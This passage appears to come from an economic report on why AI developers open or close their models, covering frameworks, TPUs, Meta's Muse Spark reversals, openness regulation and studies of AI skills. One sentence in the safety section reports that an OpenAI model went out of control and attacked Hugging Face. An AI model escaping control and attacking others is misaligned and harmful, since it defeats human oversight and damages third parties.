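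Google's competitors had another reason to prefer PyTorch. As The Gradient pointed out, Google promoted TensorFlow partly to help its cloud business, which encouraged Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to support PyTorch, the only serious alternative. Facebook did not compete with these companies in renting out processors. Counts by Yue and Nagle for 2020 to 2023 fit this explanation. Microsoft made 1,473 changes to PyTorch and 177 to TensorFlow, and Amazon made 1,081 to PyTorch and 149 to TensorFlow. But Intel made about twice as many changes to TensorFlow as to PyTorch.

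Google has since stopped trying to win this contest with TensorFlow. *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) limits future work on it to security, bug fixes and compatibility with other software. For new work in generative AI, it recommends other tools, including PyTorch and Google's newer framework, JAX. So Google lost the advantage that Stratechery had expected in 2015, which was that the industry's default tool would already suit Google's data centres.

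Google kept its data centres and its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists Gemini, Search, Photos and Maps among the products that depend on them. Google also rents TPUs to cloud customers, but many potential customers write their models in PyTorch. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* (2025) described an effort to make TPUs run PyTorch better and so weaken Nvidia's hold on the market.

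Google's engineers now have to fit its chips, called TPUs, to PyTorch, a framework that began at another company. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *TorchTPU*, describe software that should let a developer move an existing PyTorch program to TPUs by changing one setting. They also warn that many models fix one internal dimension at 64, whereas current TPUs work most efficiently at 128 or 256. Such a program may run on TPUs but use them inefficiently. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026) listed TorchTPU as still in private testing in early September 2026, with a public release expected in October.

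Releasing TensorFlow did not give Google ownership of a lasting standard, but Google's main business did not depend on owning one. Nvidia's hardware was the best fit for PyTorch, the winning framework, although Nvidia had neither released PyTorch nor controlled it.

### What comes back to the developer of a model

Users of open-weight models send back much less direct help than users of open-source software. A programmer who fixes a fault in PyTorch can submit the new code, and once a maintainer accepts it, every user gets the fix. Someone who fine-tunes a Llama model produces a separate set of weights, which Meta does not usually merge into the original. Meta can still study users' fine-tuning methods, published data and reports of failures, and use what it learns to train the next model. Competitors can study the public material too.

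This is the feedback that Jamison and Yu credit with repaying much of the cost of openness. In their economic model, the owner of an AI model first chooses how open to make it, and outside developers then choose which model to build on. More openness usually attracts more of them, and their number affects the quality of the owner's next model:

next quality = 0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × number of outside developers + an effect of the next model's size + chance

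Jamison and Yu estimate that having a hundred more outside developers was associated with a 0.05 higher score on standard tests, their measure of quality, for the next model. That is a large difference, since the average score was about 0.25. The data cover 95 models from five owners between July 2023 and October 2025, and the estimates adjust for lasting differences between owners.

That estimate rests on only 62 pairs of successive models, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. The data also don't record whether any owner used what outsiders had learned. A company with a popular model may find it easier to raise money and hire staff, and its next model could improve for that reason alone.

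The finding that immediate gains cover less than half the cost of openness is even less secure. Jamison and Yu reached it in two steps. First they assumed that each extra outside developer was immediately worth 2.5 units to the owner, ignored any future benefit, and estimated the costs that best explained how open the owners had chosen to be. Then they kept those costs, added the value of better future models, and estimated the immediate value of an extra developer. This estimate was 0.03, about one-eightieth of the value they had assumed when estimating the costs.

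Suppose, to simplify, that a little more openness attracts ten developers. Valued at 2.5 each in the first step, they are worth 25, so the estimated cost of the extra openness is also about 25. If they turn out to be worth only 0.03 each in the second step, the immediate benefit is 0.3. That leaves an apparent gap of about 24.7, and the only other explanation the equation allows is the value of future models. Using 0.03 in both steps would put the cost at about 0.3 and leave no gap.

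Jamison and Yu report that the obvious remedy, feeding the new value back into the first step and repeating until the two agree, is unstable with their data. The immediate and future benefits are also hard to separate, because both grow with the number of developers openness attracts. When the researchers tested their method on simulated data, they recovered the right values almost exactly, but they had set the costs of openness themselves, so the test checked only the second step.

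The study's measure of openness is also limited. Every model had downloadable weights and received full marks for them, so the scores differed only on criteria such as the licence, documentation and ease of fine-tuning. Because the study had no closed models for comparison, its results concern how freely a company releases a model after deciding to publish the weights, and offer little evidence about why Meta or Alibaba published weights in the first place.

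Jamison and Yu also estimated the immediate benefit separately for four owners, and only Alibaba's was clearly above zero. That would make sense for a company that sells cloud computing alongside its models, although the estimate relies on the same inferred costs. User feedback may well be very valuable to developers, but this study doesn't show how valuable, or that it is worth more than what they earn immediately.

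Developers of open-weight models also keep more control over them than Meta now has over PyTorch. The PyTorch Foundation hosts four major projects, all of which are software for training or running models rather than trained models. A company that builds on Qwen has no vote on what Alibaba trains next or whether it publishes the weights, though the company's experience with Qwen may tie it to Alibaba.

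## When a firm opens its models and when it closes them

Developers decide model by model whether to publish weights, and several have changed their policy. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed, and published open-weight models again in August 2025. Meta gave away its Llama models, kept their successor closed in April 2026, and opened a later version of it in October. Each change of policy affects only later models and, as Bostrom warned, a company that is open early on isn't committed to staying open.

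The argument about complements explains why a company might want free models to exist, but it doesn't explain why Meta changed its mind twice in 2026 about opening its models, since it sold the same advertising all year. Two economic theories come closer to explaining the timing. One is about how far a company's model is ahead of the free alternatives, and the other is about how easily its customers can leave.

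### The size of the lead

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examined 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general ability marked out of 100. It compared each model's score with that of the best open model available at the time, and checked whether the developer had opened the new one. When a model's lead over the best open model was 10 points larger, its chance of being opened was 10 to 11 percentage points lower. When the lead was held constant, the score itself made almost no difference. Developers apparently cared more about a model's advantage over free alternatives than about how good it was overall.

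For-profit developers other than Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 18 percentage points less likely than non-profit ones to open a model with a similar score and lead. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, which puts them roughly level with the non-profits. The 21-point figure is uncertain. Its 95% range is about 3 to 39 points, which is probably too narrow because it treats every model as a separate decision, although only three companies made those decisions. The result about leads could also have another cause, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic built most of the best closed models and may have had reasons for secrecy unrelated to their lead.

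Habibi offers a theory to explain the pattern. A company has a better model than the best free one, and it owns some share of all the applications that could use such a model. In each period it can sell access to the owners of the other applications, or it can open the model for good. If the model stays closed, only the company's own work improves it:

next quality = current quality + *a* × the company's own computing

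If the company opens the model, everybody's work improves it:

next quality = current quality + *a* × the company's own computing + *b* × everyone else's computing

A company that opens its model gives up access fees now, but the model improves faster, which benefits the company's own applications. Outsiders will pay more for access when the company's lead is large, so once the lead passes a certain size, the company earns more by keeping the model closed.

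The company's share of the applications matters too. A small developer with few applications gains little from a better model and does best by selling access. A company that owns nearly all the applications also gains little from opening its model, because few outsiders are left to help improve it. Suppose outsiders' help is proportional to their share of the applications, and the company's benefit from that help is proportional to its own share. A company with a tenth of the applications then gains 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, one with half gains 0.25, and one with nine tenths gains 0.09. Habibi's full calculation includes the lost fees and runs over many periods, but it has the same inverted U shape. Companies with a middling share are willing to open a model with a larger lead than companies with a small or large share.

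Habibi chose the numbers in that calculation for illustration, so we can't use it to find where the peak lies. Patent applications suggest that even the largest companies are some way from owning everything. IBM filed more applications involving text generation than any other company, but they covered only a quarter of the technical categories that appear in such applications. Microsoft's covered 12%. Patents are a rough guide, since many products never appear in a patent application.

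The theory also depends on outsiders doing useful work on an open model, and Habibi looked for signs of this after Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. The study compared about 6,400 people who had contributed code to research on language models with about 4,800 programmers on projects outside AI. Depending on the method, the language-model group's activity on GitHub rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group's. But it was already rising before the release, during an exceptionally busy few months for the field, and Habibi couldn't see who had used LLaMA. Public code contributions rose clearly only among academics. The study supports the idea that a release stimulates research, though it doesn't show how much of that research was useful to Meta.

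### A customer who may leave

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; current version November 2026) is about a different risk, that openness can help a customer switch to a rival. Its theory has two periods and three main parties: an incumbent that already sells a model, an entrant that will offer a rival model later, and a deployer, a firm that builds an application on someone else's model.

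1. The incumbent sets a fee, which can be either high or low, and decides how open to be.
2. The deployer decides how much work to put into adapting the model. Openness makes this work cheaper, and a low fee leaves the deployer more of the revenue from each use. A better application attracts more use.
3. As people use the application, the deployer learns how the incumbent's model behaves, which makes later work on that model cheaper.
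4. The entrant arrives with an equally capable model and a low fee. Whatever the incumbent published earlier also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt.
5. The deployer stays or switches, whichever is more profitable.

Openness here covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including its weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The fee is what the developer charges to use the model on its own service. Alibaba is the main example. It publishes the weights of Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. Its rivals can benefit from what it publishes. DeepSeek built one version of its R1 model on Qwen2.5-32B, and the same free fine-tuning software supports both, so a company that had set up its tools for Qwen could reuse much of that work with DeepSeek's model.

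To build an application of quality *Q* in the first period, the deployer spends *cQ*² / (1 + openness), where *c* is a constant. In the second period, its costs depend on whether it stays:

staying: *cQ*² / [(1 + *k* × earlier use) × (1 + incumbent's current openness)]

switching: *cQ*² / [(1 + incumbent's earlier openness) × (1 + entrant's openness)]

The number *k* measures how much the deployer's experience helps with the incumbent's model. In the second period, both developers charge the low fee and open their models fully, because there is no third period in which openness could hurt them. Since their fees and current openness are the same, the deployer stays with the incumbent if *k* × earlier use is at least the incumbent's earlier openness.

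More openness in the first period increases use of the incumbent's model, and therefore experience with it, which ties the deployer to the incumbent. But openness also helps the entrant, and this effect grows faster. An incumbent that wants to keep the deployer as a customer must limit its openness. Charging a low fee lets it be more open, because a low fee increases use without helping the entrant.

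This leaves the incumbent with three strategies. In the first, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens its model fully, earns what it can and lets the deployer leave. In Defend, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. In Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the deployer gains enough experience to stay even though the model is fairly open.

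The paper's main numerical example has the deployer earning 5 per unit of use, with fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. The incumbent's total profit then depends on *k* as follows:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Fee it chooses | Openness it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | High | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | High | 0.33 |
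| 0.26 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 | Low | 1.41 |

When experience counts for little (a low *k*), the incumbent could keep its customer only by being very secretive, and it would lose too much business now, so harvest is the most profitable strategy. Once *k* passes about 0.19, defend becomes more profitable and openness drops sharply. Above about 0.24, experience ties the customer to the incumbent so strongly that the incumbent does better to cut its fee, encourage as much use as possible and open up again. A developer whose customers become harder to lose may therefore close its model first and reopen it later.

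The theory assumes that the two models are equally capable and that the deployer considers only the current period's profit when deciding how much work to do. It also leaves out companies that download the weights and run them on their own machines or a rival's cloud. If they can do that, a developer will struggle to charge a high fee for a fully open model. The theory therefore fits decisions about documentation, tools and paid hosting better than the decision to publish weights.

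### Meta changes course twice

Meta released the first LLaMA for non-commercial use only, and allowed commercial use with LLaMA 2 in July 2023. At the time, it owned some of the world's most popular applications but had no model that could beat the best closed ones. Under Habibi's theory, a company in that position would open its models. Zuckerberg said that he did not expect "a large amount of revenue in the near term" from the models.

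Llama 4 went badly. Critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the tests used to judge it, according to *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data company, for $14.3 billion and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. It also began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The reorganised laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Outside Meta, only selected partners could build on it, through a private preview. Fortune (2026) considered this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

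Muse Spark was relatively weak at coding, as Quartz (2026) reported, but in Meta's own tests it beat the best closed models at answering difficult health questions and doing web research. Habibi's theory would explain the closed release if Meta now had something that outsiders would pay for. Yet Meta offered no general paid access until July, when it released Muse Spark 1.1. For three months the model earned little from outsiders, and Meta went without the improvements that open weights might have brought. Perhaps Meta needed the time to build a paid service, or cared more about putting the model into its own products.

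In July, Meta undercut most comparable models on price. Zuckerberg complained that other laboratories' prices had "very high margins", and *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can cover its costs from advertising. Weiss (2026) reported Meta's claim that the new version surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A month later, on 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a personal computer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

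Meta kept the promise on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the software Meta released alongside the model for running and fine-tuning it. But Meta had by then launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

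Competition from free models grew much stronger between April and August. In mid-July the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Moonshot released the full weights. Less than four weeks after that test result, Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. By then Chinese developers led in open-weight models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The closed Muse Spark had lost much of whatever lead it had over models that customers could download, and Habibi's theory favours opening in that situation. The theory also fits Meta's decision to keep the stronger Muse Wonder closed. Meta's share of the world's applications hardly changed in these months, so the inverted U can't explain the timing.

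The theory of Xu and colleagues fits Meta less well. Meta now looks more like the entrant than the incumbent, because it is using low prices and open weights to attract companies that have already built their products on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. But the theory simply assumes that the entrant charges a low fee, and the entrant opens fully because the theory doesn't include any later period. It also doesn't cover a developer that lets Amazon, Google and Microsoft distribute its weights, as Meta did in October.

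Meta is also its own most important deployer. Xu and colleagues consider a company that owns both the model and the application and uses no other model. In their analysis, such a company opens fully because its application can't switch to a rival's model. This fits Llama but not the closed Muse Spark, which Meta intended as the basis for the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. That lock-in also gives Meta little reason to publish anything, since its engineers can read internal documentation even if outsiders can't.

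### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

OpenAI's decisions fit the theory about leads fairly well. It opened GPT-2, which had limited abilities, but sold access to GPT-3, which was far ahead of any open model. When it released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache licence on 5 August 2025, free models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were already available. It kept its flagship models closed.

Neither theory accounts for a company that opens one model and closes another, though this is now common. Google gives away small Gemma models and sells Gemini, and Meta now has Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder. A weaker free model costs its developer little if most of its users would otherwise have chosen another company's free model, but it becomes expensive once paying customers find it good enough. The company therefore has to consider how far its closed model is ahead of its own open model, as well as its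 lead over rivals.

Moonshot is the hardest case for Habibi's theory. It is a start-up with few applications of its own, and Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models when it came out. By the theory, both facts should have led Moonshot to sell access and keep the weights private. But it published them, though under a tighter licence than before. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 under the very permissive MIT licence, as DeepSeek had done with R1. These companies had reasons to publish that the theory doesn't include.

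Alibaba's behaviour fits both theories better. After restricting commercial use of the larger Qwen 3.8-Max, it launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, and said the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If the comparison was accurate, Alibaba closed its model when its lead over the free alternatives was probably growing.

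Alibaba may also have thought that its customers were now less likely to leave. By August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, so many people had experience adapting it. In Xu and colleagues' terms, that could be a move from Harvest to Defend. But the count covers published models rather than paying customers, and Xu and colleagues warn that such figures don't measure how strongly experience ties a deployer to one developer. A single closed release fits both explanations equally well.

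### Safety, governments and reputation

Neither theory accounts for the harm a model might do once its developer can no longer recall it. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Wang cited security as well as performance in explaining Meta's approach. Safety and profit both give a company reasons to keep its strongest model closed, so outsiders can seldom tell which one led to the decision.

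Safety measures on closed models can also increase demand for open ones. After an OpenAI model went out of control and attacked Hugging Face, the company said it had used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, BNN Bloomberg reported.

Governments affect these decisions too. In his August essay, Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked the US government to remove obstacles to American ones. He also defended distillation, writing that it was important to protect the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe" (quoted in ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). The Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

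In Habibi's theory, a company with a small lead gains when outsiders become better at improving open models, and one with a large lead gains when they become worse at it. As the theory predicts, Meta, which trailed its closed rivals, lobbied for rules that would help open developers. The theory leaves out the possibility that a company releases a model partly to strengthen its case with the government, which Nolan thinks Meta probably hopes to do. State support for Chinese developers may also help explain why Moonshot releases its models.

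The role of reputation is less clear. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after several disappointing models. But many developers had built projects on Llama, and closing Muse Spark made them worry about what would happen to those projects. If developers remember being let down, each reversal makes the next open release less attractive to build on, however good the weights are. Neither theory accounts for this, because deployers in both respond only to current fees, tools and models.

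### Rules that require or reward openness

Xu and colleagues find that a government requirement for more openness can backfire when the incumbent would otherwise have followed the low-fee strategy. In the last row of the table, where *k* is 0.26, the incumbent charges 0.5 and chooses an openness of 1.41 if left alone. Requiring the full 1.5 makes the entrant's model attractive enough for the deployer to leave. The incumbent then has no future business to protect, so it raises its fee to 2.5.

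The deployer responds by putting less work into its application, whose quality falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period. In the second period, quality rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, because the entrant's model has become easier to adapt. Over both periods, the rule lowers the sum of everyone's profits and the benefit to users by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

With these numbers, the trap exists only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range the paper studies. The same rule helps when *k* is between 0.19 and 0.257, and below 0.19 it changes nothing because the incumbent opens fully anyway.

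The result also depends on the assumption that a deployer's experience is useless with any other model. When Xu and colleagues assumed that some experience carries over, the incumbent had more trouble keeping its customer, and the low-fee strategy became less attractive. In the same example, the trap disappears once experience is about 2% as useful with the entrant's model as with the incumbent's. Much of what a company learns from running an AI application, such as which tasks its users want done and how to test the answers, would surely carry over better than that. The trap is a reason to watch fees after a mandate, but a poor argument against mandates in general.

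No existing law imposes full openness of this kind. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require specified documents and disclosures, and developers give some of the European documentation only to the authorities or to firms that build on their models. A confidential report to a regulator doesn't make a rival's model easier to adapt, so it shouldn't have the same effects.

A subsidy for using AI can backfire similarly. In another of the paper's examples, the possible fees are 2.5 and 0.8, and the government pays the deployer 0.5 for each unit of use. When *k* is 0.185, the incumbent would charge 0.8 without the subsidy. The subsidy increases use at either fee, but each extra unit earns the incumbent more at the higher fee, so it switches to 2.5. The deployer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, and the incumbent also cuts openness from 0.64 to 0.38 to keep its customer. Use falls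 in both periods, and the deployer and its users are worse off, even without counting the cost to taxpayers.

This happens only when *k* lies between about 0.180 and 0.187. At much lower values, between 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy instead leads the incumbent to open fully and let the deployer leave, and both developers, the deployer and users gain. The sudden jump in price is also partly due to the assumption that only two fees are possible. A real company could raise its price slightly, a case Xu and colleagues leave to future research.

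Governments can also reward openness by exempting open-source models from other rules, but then they have to define "open source". Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, found little agreement on a definition. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the developer charges for them. Under Singapore's framework, an open-source model should come with everything needed to retrain it from scratch, including the data. A proposed American law mentioned open-source models without defining them. Many developers call their models open source even when the licences restrict commercial use.

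In the theory of Qiu and colleagues, a regulator sets a minimum level of openness, and a developer that falls short pays a penalty, which stands for the cost of complying with the rules that open-source models escape. The developer then chooses how open to be, and a specialist firm adapts the model and shares the revenue. The developer meets the standard only if the penalty is larger than

required openness × (revenue share given up + cost of a safe, documented release − gain in reputation − hosting costs saved)

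A stricter definition of openness therefore needs a larger penalty. So does a better model, because the developer gives up more revenue by opening it. If the penalty is too small, the developer pays it and keeps its model closed. Both firms are then worse off than with no rule, and the model is no more open. If the definition is very strict and the penalty very large, the developer may not release the model at all.

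When the penalty is large enough to make the developer open a model it would otherwise keep closed, the effect depends on how good the model is. If the model is weak, both firms can gain, because the specialist can improve it a great deal once it is open and the developer can bargain for a larger share of the higher revenue. With a strong model, the specialist gains and the adapted product still improves, but the developer loses income from paid access. Qiu and colleagues suggest varying the penalty with a model's performance, so that the developers of the best models can't treat it as a routine business expense. Their calculation includes the developer's cost of releasing a model safely, but not the harm to other people from an unsafe release.

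## What free frameworks did to AI skills and talent

Companies open or close their technology for their own benefit, but the optimists of 2015 hoped that AI skills and top talent would both spread widely. TensorFlow is the best test of both hopes. Its release surprised most of the industry and happened on a known date, so researchers can compare skills and talent before and after it.

### Rock's study of the TensorFlow release

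In *Engineering value* (2022), Daniel Rock, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for effects of the release on the skills people listed on LinkedIn and on the stock-market value of their employers. Rock had access to more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from the site, and matched them to the quarterly accounts of listed companies, excluding Google, from 2014 to 2017.

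In late 2015, LinkedIn members began adding skills in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) much faster than before. Google searches for deep learning and activity around AI software on GitHub picked up at about the same time. Some of the growth in listed skills may have come from members relabeling what they already knew, since they write their own profiles and job seekers have a reason to list fashionable skills. But the rise in all three measures at once suggests that some people were learning new skills.

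Rock was mainly interested in who profited. Skilled staff make money for a company only if it also has complementary assets, such as data, internal software and ways of working, which rarely appear in its accounts. Rock inferred that a company had such assets if it already employed people with AI skills, because it presumably had something for them to work on. Fewer than half of the companies employed anyone with those skills at the end of 2015.

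Rock then compared how much market value companies with different levels of AI skill gained after the release. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between companies and of any shock that affects them all equally. Rock also adjusted for each company's assets, its employees' total years of education and, in most versions, their other technical skills. In a second method, Rock combined companies without AI skills, weighting them so that their market value before the release moved like that of companies with AI skills. Rock treated the gap between the two groups after the release as the effect.

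| What Rock compared | Estimated gain in market value after the release |
|---|---|
| All companies, by how much AI skill they had | $7.2 million to $11.2 million for each 1% more AI skills |
| The same, without the fifth of companies with the most AI skills | $3.1 million to $3.3 million for each 1% more |
| 605 companies with any AI skills, against a mix of companies with none | $1.6 billion per company |
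| 60 companies with deep-learning skills, against a mix of companies without them | $14.3 billion per company |

The $11 million in Rock's summary is the top of the first range. A company whose staff listed 10% more AI skills than those of an otherwise similar company gained roughly $70 million to $110 million more in market value. Leaving out the heaviest users of AI cuts the estimate by more than half, to about $3 million, and leaves only weak statistical evidence for it. Most of the dollar gain therefore went to companies that were already far ahead.

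The last two rows compare whole companies instead of small differences in skill. The $14.3 billion is the average for the 60 companies that already used deep learning, with a 95% range of about $5 billion to $24 billion. The total for all 60 is about $860 billion, which is hard to attribute to one free library.

### Why a cheaper skill makes other assets more valuable

Rock's explanation applies the earlier argument about complements to workers instead of software. Suppose a retailer has spent years collecting sales data. Using the data to forecast demand would bring in $300,000 a year, but the specialist who does it costs $280,000, which leaves a profit of $20,000. Then a free tool makes the skill much easier to learn, and investors expect the specialist's pay to fall to $200,000, which would raise the profit to $100,000. The retailer's shares are worth more immediately, even though it hasn't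 hired anyone or sold more. A competitor without the data gains much less, because it would have to pay to collect the data first.

Rock compares this to refinancing, because the company invested when it expected to pay high wages for skilled staff and can now expect to pay lower ones. Some of its gain comes at the expense of specialists, who would have earned more if the skill had stayed rare. Rock had no detailed pay data, so could not check whether wages fell.

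The study supports this explanation mainly by ruling out others. Rock found no sign that companies with more AI skills began to earn more from the same assets and staff between 2014 and 2017, as they should have if TensorFlow had made companies more productive straight away. Investors also do not appear to have favoured companies whose employees did work that machine learning could change, such as routine sorting or prediction. Those companies did not gain value from the release, and towards the end of 2017 they began to lose it.

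An earlier finding fits the idea that skilled staff are partly a sign of something else the company owns. Rock reported in *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2018) that listed American companies were worth about $854,000 more for each additional engineer they employed. When Rock tried to isolate the effect of adding one engineer, it was indistinguishable from zero.

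### How much of the gain was due to TensorFlow

The study uses quarterly data, so anything else that happened in late 2015 could have contributed to the result. Rock accepts this, and argues that what matters is a sudden growth in the supply of AI skills around that time, whether or not TensorFlow caused all of it. But investors may also have become keener on AI for other reasons, which could have raised the same companies' share prices even if specialists were no cheaper to hire. OpenAI launched in December 2015, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat one of the world's best Go players.

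Rock ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis for skills that TensorFlow should not have affected much. These included management, advertising, linear regression (a much older statistical method) and A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. The market value associated with deep learning skills jumped when Google released TensorFlow, but the value associated with the placebo skills did not. This is evidence against a general rise in the value of companies with analytical staff as the explanation. Growing enthusiasm for AI could still explain the result, because it would also have favoured deep learning over linear regression. Rock acknowledges that the jump for deep learning might be noise.

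To allow for hype, Rock also adjusted for each company's recent market value. The estimate fell to $7.2 million per 1% of AI skills but remained statistically significant. It is less certain how investors in 2015 would have known which companies employed AI specialists, since detailed staff data were less common then. For the comparisons between whole companies, investors only needed to know roughly which ones were using AI.

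The size of the companies is a bigger problem. Most of Rock's figures are in dollars, and a 10% rise adds $40 billion to a company worth $400 billion but $40 million to one worth $400 million. The 60 users of deep learning presumably included some of the largest technology companies, whose shares did very well in 2016 and 2017 for many reasons, including growth in advertising and cloud computing. Companies with AI skills had also tended to do better than others before the release. Matching companies on earlier changes in value helps, but it can't remove the effect of a boom that started later.

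The direction of Rock's result is therefore more believable than its size. Companies that already owned what AI needs probably gained when the skill became easier to learn, but nobody can say with confidence that Google's decision was worth $14 billion to each of them.

### Skills spread well beyond specialists

Rock's data stop in 2017 and show little about who was learning. *Workforce Reskilling for AI* (Tambe, 2025) used job advertisements and employment records to track a broader group of "algorithmic" skills, which includes AI and data science. By 2016, only a third of the American advertisements that asked for these skills were for jobs in information technology. Others were for jobs in fields such as finance and marketing.

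Employment records from large listed companies show that by 2021 algorithmic skills had reached 10% more non-technical occupations than in 2010. Skills in networks and cloud computing instead became more concentrated among specialists.

Tambe also measured how common algorithmic skills were among managers, scientists, lawyers and other experts who make decisions. At first these skills were much more common at the most valuable companies. By 2021 the others had largely caught up, which Tambe attributes to a larger supply of people with the skills. This is close to what the optimists of 2015 had hoped for. But every company in the sample was publicly traded, and the average one was worth more than $57 billion, so the study can't show whether small businesses caught up too.

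Investors valued a company's spending on AI and data science about 15% more highly when the skills were one standard deviation more widespread among its experts. But this premium disappears when Tambe compares each company only with itself over time. Seven years may be too short for companies to change much, or well-run companies may tend to have both widespread skills and high valuations without one causing the other.

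Free frameworks account for only part of this spread. Tambe found that non-technical decision makers were more likely to adopt tools that required no programming, and TensorFlow required a lot of it. Many of these people probably benefited from free frameworks indirectly, by using products that programmers had built with them.

Demand for AI skills has continued to grow. According to figures Rock quotes, machine learning rose from 0.1% of job postings in 2013 to 0.5% in 2020. On a different, broader measure, Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* put AI skills at about 1.8% of American postings in 2024, and Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* put them at 2.6% in 2025. Singapore's share rose from 3.2% to almost 4.8% between 2024 and 2025.

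The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that American universities awarded about 95,000 master's degrees in subjects related to AI software in 2024, 82% more than in 2022. These subjects include general programming and applied mathematics, so not all of the graduates can train a neural network.

The skills people are learning have also changed. LinkedIn now separates AI engineering (building and deploying systems) from AI literacy (familiarity with AI tools). Stanford HAI found that literacy had grown faster than engineering in most countries. In the United States, the fastest-growing literacy skill in 2025 was prompting, or writing instructions for a model. People can learn prompting without using a framework, so chat assistants and coding tools probably explain more of the latest growth than TensorFlow or PyTorch does.

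### The few who can build leading systems

Making a skill easier to learn does not necessarily produce more top experts. In Rock's theory, people learn a skill if the extra pay exceeds the cost of learning it, which is lower for abler people. Suppose the skill adds $30,000 to someone's pay, and learning it costs $60,000 divided by a score for ability. Only people who score above 2 will learn it. If a free tool halves the cost, people who score between 1 and 2 will learn it too. People who score 10 would have learned it anyway, though they may now learn more of it. A framework can therefore add many new practitioners while hardly changing the number of people who can design a leading model.

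Universities were already losing many of their AI researchers to companies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI faculty from universities as in 2006.

The yearly counts from Stanford HAI show that much of this shift came before TensorFlow. They cover new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, universities or government:

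| Year | New AI PhDs | To industry | To universities | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2015 | 123 | 77 | 42 | 63% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

By 2024 industry's share was almost back to its 2015 level. There were 80 more graduates in 2024 than in 2022, and 66 of the additional graduates went to universities. Universities may not keep this gain. Among American PhDs in all areas of computing, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025, according to CRA, the association of computing research departments in North America.

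New PhDs are only a rough guide to where the best researchers are, because most of them will never lead the training of a major model. The models and papers that researchers produce are another clue. According to the United Nations University, companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. But Stanford HAI reports that companies working without outside partners wrote only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 for 2022.

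These figures are compatible if companies still do much of the leading work but publish less of it. UNU notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code and parameter counts for several of their largest systems. Citation counts would then understate how many top researchers work in industry. Bostrom had expected openness to help companies hire, but the leading ones evidently found they could still recruit while keeping more secrets.

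### Pay at the top

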